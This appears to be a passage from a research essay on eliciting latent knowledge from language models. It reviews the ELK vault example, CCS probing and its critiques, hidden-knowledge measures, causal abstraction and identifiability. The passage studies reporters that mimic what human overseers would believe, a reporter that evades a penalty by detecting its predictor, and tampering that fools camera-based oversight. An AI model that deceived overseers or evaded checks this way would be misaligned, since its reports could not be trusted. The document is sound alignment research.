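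Of the ten prompts "The digit of π in decimal place 10⁵⁰ is 0", "… is 1" and so on up to 9, exactly one is true, and nobody knows which. A network with random weights still gives the true statement a state of its own, so there is a decoder that outputs "true" for that state and "false" for the other nine. But to write this decoder down, someone would first have to work out the digit. The knowledge would then be in the decoder, and the state would only identify the prompt.

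Facts stored in a model's weights cause a different problem. The weights stay fixed while the inputs vary, so the fact that Paris is the capital of France does not divide the inputs into blocks. It can appear only in how the model sorts statements, for example in whether "The capital of France is Paris" gets a state close to those of other true statements. A second model, trained on texts from a world where the capital is Lyon, would almost surely have the same partition, although it had learned different facts. One could count the training data as part of the input, but this would probably make the definition trivial again, because even a small change in the training data slightly alters the weights, and with them nearly every state.

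### Two reporters that agree on every checked answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

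People can train the reporter only on cases where they can tell what happened, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts and uses them to answer. The human simulator extracts only the actions and the predicted video from the state, then answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

In a small version of the problem, let a be 1 if the diamond is in place, and let b be 1 if someone has made the camera show a diamond whether or not one is there.

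| a | b | Diamond on video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where a person who trusts the video would give the wrong label. The state (a, b) determines both answers, so the block definition counts both as known. Restricting the reader to linear rules does not exclude either reporter, because the direct translator answers yes when a exceeds 0.5 and the human simulator answers yes when a + b exceeds 0.5. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

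Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera will show afterwards. This argument applies only to differences that affect the video. In one of their examples, the thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, so a predictor must keep track of the screen to predict the rip. If the tampering never left a visible trace, a predictor could represent the tampered and untampered situations identically and still predict every video perfectly.

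They then looked for training methods that favour the direct translator, and tried to construct a counterexample to each. One method penalises a reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation, because the human simulator depends on the finished video. This can fail if a thief disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, because the predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone.

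One could instead penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, since the human simulator needs only the video. A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising answers that are inconsistent across similar cases. They suspect that a reporter could learn to pass such checks without being honest, but they call their argument for this far from conclusive. *ELK prize results*, from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. In its counterexample, the reporter uses the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

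These counterexamples show that each method could fail, which matters to Christiano and colleagues because they want a method that works in the worst case. The counterexamples do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a more practical approach to the same distinction. It trains a language model under many levels of oversight, in the hope that the model can then respond as it would to an ideal evaluator.

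### Simple probes, new topics and untrained networks

A simple decoder cannot store an answer to every prompt, but a linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers can still fit any true-or-false labelling of 4,097 states, unless the states all lie on one hyperplane. Its accuracy on the training statements is therefore weak evidence, and accuracy on new topics is better. If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry, it cannot have learned the chemistry from its labels, so the two sets of states must share some feature that correlates with truth.

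That feature may be something other than truth, such as being widely believed or resembling encyclopedia text, because most true statements that people can check also have these properties. Testing a probe on more topics that people can check does not show which property it detects, just as testing on more cases without tampering does not distinguish the two reporters.

Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much the probe can learn from the wording alone, without any facts in the weights. If the probe does better on the trained network, the improvement must come from training, but training on human text teaches a model what people believe as well as what is true.

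How a state represents features can affect which one a probe picks up. Suppose one coordinate records whether the diamond is there and another records whether the video shows one, each as −1 or +1. In the training data they always agree, and both values are equally common. A logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights gives the two coordinates equal weight. When the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, they cancel out and the probe gives even odds. Now suppose the network records the video as −2 or +2 instead, which leaves the partition unchanged. The probe's weight on the video is now twice its weight on the diamond, so the video counts four times as much and the probe classifies the diamond as present.

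### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It subtracts the average state of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word ends the text. It then trains a linear probe p to give each statement a probability of being true, using the loss

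[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uninformatively giving 0.5 to both. The method sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Probes trained on one task also worked on others.

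They then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Here the probe found correct answers that the model's output did not give. But most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss does not distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has more than ten words, setting p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 for questions with the feature, and swapping the values for the others, makes both terms of the loss zero. For N questions there are 2ᴺ such labellings, all with zero loss.

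A linear probe may be unable to express most of these labellings, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what the method finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on them. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead detected which word had been added with 100% accuracy.

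Next they added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a subtler version, every prompt described Alice's general views but not her opinion of the particular text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies.

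Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the states. They cite an estimate that splitting the states along their direction of greatest variation works 97% to 98% as well as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two groups of statements, but that the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

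They also expect later methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe. This is the human simulator problem again, since representing the beliefs of the people who write a text can help a model predict it.

### Knowing more than the output shows

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a score S for each answer to a question q, the degree of knowledge is

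K = share of pairs (right answer a, wrong answer w) with S(q, a) > S(q, w).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers significantly better than every external one.

For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name confuses the model because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs to rank.

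| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another language model to judge which were right. They added the reference answer if it was not among the samples. The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

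In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the candidates had always included the reference answer.

The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, which is meaningless without some restriction because a score could just look up the answers. The study measured the gap between one probe and three output-based scores. The probe also had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no such training. Because the test questions were separate from the training questions, the probe could not memorise the test answers, but it could still learn what right answers tend to look like. A score trained on the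 question and answer text alone would show how much this contributes to the gap.

The output can also do better than a probe. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked it to list what it would avoid, it named fewer of the five than before. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after training on examples and to 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

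Agarwal then trained probes to predict, from the state at the end of the prompt, which of these ingredients a recipe would leave out.

| Predictor | Accuracy on 100 new dishes |
|---|---|
| How often recipes leave out each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe | 81.6% |
| Best probe overall, a small neural network | 83.8% |
| The model's answer about what it would use | 87.8% |

The best probe beat the simple frequencies by only 6.4 points, and almost all of that gain came from soy sauce and sugar. Part of the gain may reflect which ingredients a dish normally needs. The model's own answer had a further advantage, because listing ingredients for the same dish is very close to the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

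It is also doubtful that these figures concern a learned ban, because the probe's labels do not seem to come from a model that had learned it. A model that leaves out all five ingredients nine times in ten would leave out garlic at least that often, but garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes behind the labels. The study shows that a probe is not automatically a better source than the output, but the probe was predicting the model's own behaviour, not the truth of a statement.

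### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A model may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers also change the hidden state and observe what happens to the output. Causal abstraction formalizes this test by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that might describe how it works. For example, the text "Ann and Ben met at a café. Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Ann". A variable in the algorithm might record whether the giver was named first or second. The test has three steps.

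1. Run the network on two texts, a base and a source, and record its state for each.
2. Apply an invertible map to both states, and copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from the source to the base.
3. Undo the map, run the rest of the network from the changed state, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same change to its variable.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs give different states at every layer and that every output can result from some state.

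The reason is much the same as with the digits of π. The state identifies the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable and put it in separate coordinates, even if the network never computes it. After the swap, the inverse map can carry out the rest of the algorithm by returning a state that leads to the required output.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments the maps succeeded even when it could not. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps for the giving task on Pythia language models of several sizes, and the maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. On the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, so their accuracy did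 reflect what the model had learned.

Training may not find a perfect map even when one exists. In another experiment with small networks, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map, which the team attributes to the map's limited capacity. Researchers therefore have to choose between linear maps, which may miss information that a model uses, and flexible maps, which may succeed on a model that cannot do the task.

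Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Its value is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Another direction in the state, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Rotating the axes by 45° gives a coordinate that adds gender and number with equal weight. The base sentence, "The man next to the counter", has the values (−3, −1), and the source, with "woman" instead, has (3, −1). Copying the combined coordinate from the source moves the base to (0, 2), and the verb changes to "are". This makes gender seem to control the verb, although the added neuron affects nothing in normal use.

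They trained linear maps that found such false features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about how a model works. Similarly, a direction that separates true statements from false ones could be combined with an unrelated direction that controls whether the model answers "Yes".

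*MechELK* (2026) brings out latent knowledge by adding a multiple of a "knowledge direction" to the model's state and reading the changed answer. It adds the same vector for every question, so the vector cannot supply a separate answer to each one. But it sets the vector's strength to maximise accuracy on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and the direct translator and the human simulator would both do well on those.

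### What behaviour can establish

An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal activations. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) works out which properties of a representation follow from outputs alone.

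A predictor can be written as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h computes the state and the head c turns it into an output. Many pairs (h, c) can give the same predictor, and the set of all such pairs is called a fiber. The predictor determines a property of h exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If the property differs between two pairs in the fiber, we cannot tell from the outputs which pair is inside the model.

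In the vault example, suppose a model outputs whether the video shows a diamond. One version has the state (a, b) and a head that computes "a or b". Another stores only the value of "a or b" as its state, and its head outputs that value unchanged. Their outputs are identical, but only the first state determines whether the diamond is really there. By contrast, any fact that is a function of the output c(h(x)) is also a function of h(x), so every state in the fiber must determine it.

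The property "the state determines whether the statement is true" passes Sevetlidis's criterion among transformer language models, but only because it holds for almost all of them, trained or not. However, models with the same outputs do differ in how easily a limited reader can extract the answer.

Sevetlidis gives a general way to build such models. Add any information q(x) to the state and let the head ignore it:

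h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

The outputs stay the same, but the new state may no longer be minimal, and a probe can now find q. The gender neuron in the thought experiment is an addition of this kind. Sevetlidis added image-type labels to the states of a network that classified pictures of household and office objects. A probe's accuracy at identifying the type rose from 66.7% to 100%, and none of the network's predictions changed.

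Restricting the class of models can rule out such additions. For example, if the head never maps two different states to the same output, any change to the input that preserves the output must also preserve the state. Researchers can also measure the states directly, as probes do. Under this criterion, it may therefore still be possible to find latent knowledge, but not to infer it from outputs without further assumptions.

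Sevetlidis also compared networks trained in different ways on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pictured against water or land. He chose versions with similar accuracy at classifying the birds and trained probes to identify the background from their states. The table gives averages over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst, and effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the states vary.

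| Training method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Narrow layer (bottleneck) | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty on changes when the image is altered | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Pulling together states with the same label | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

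Networks with almost the same accuracy had very different states. But their predictions were not identical, so they were not in the same fiber, and the experiment illustrates the criterion without testing it. The two bottleneck methods made the background harder to read from the state but did not improve worst-group accuracy. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs was about 8 to 12 points, so the differences between methods on that measure are uncertain.
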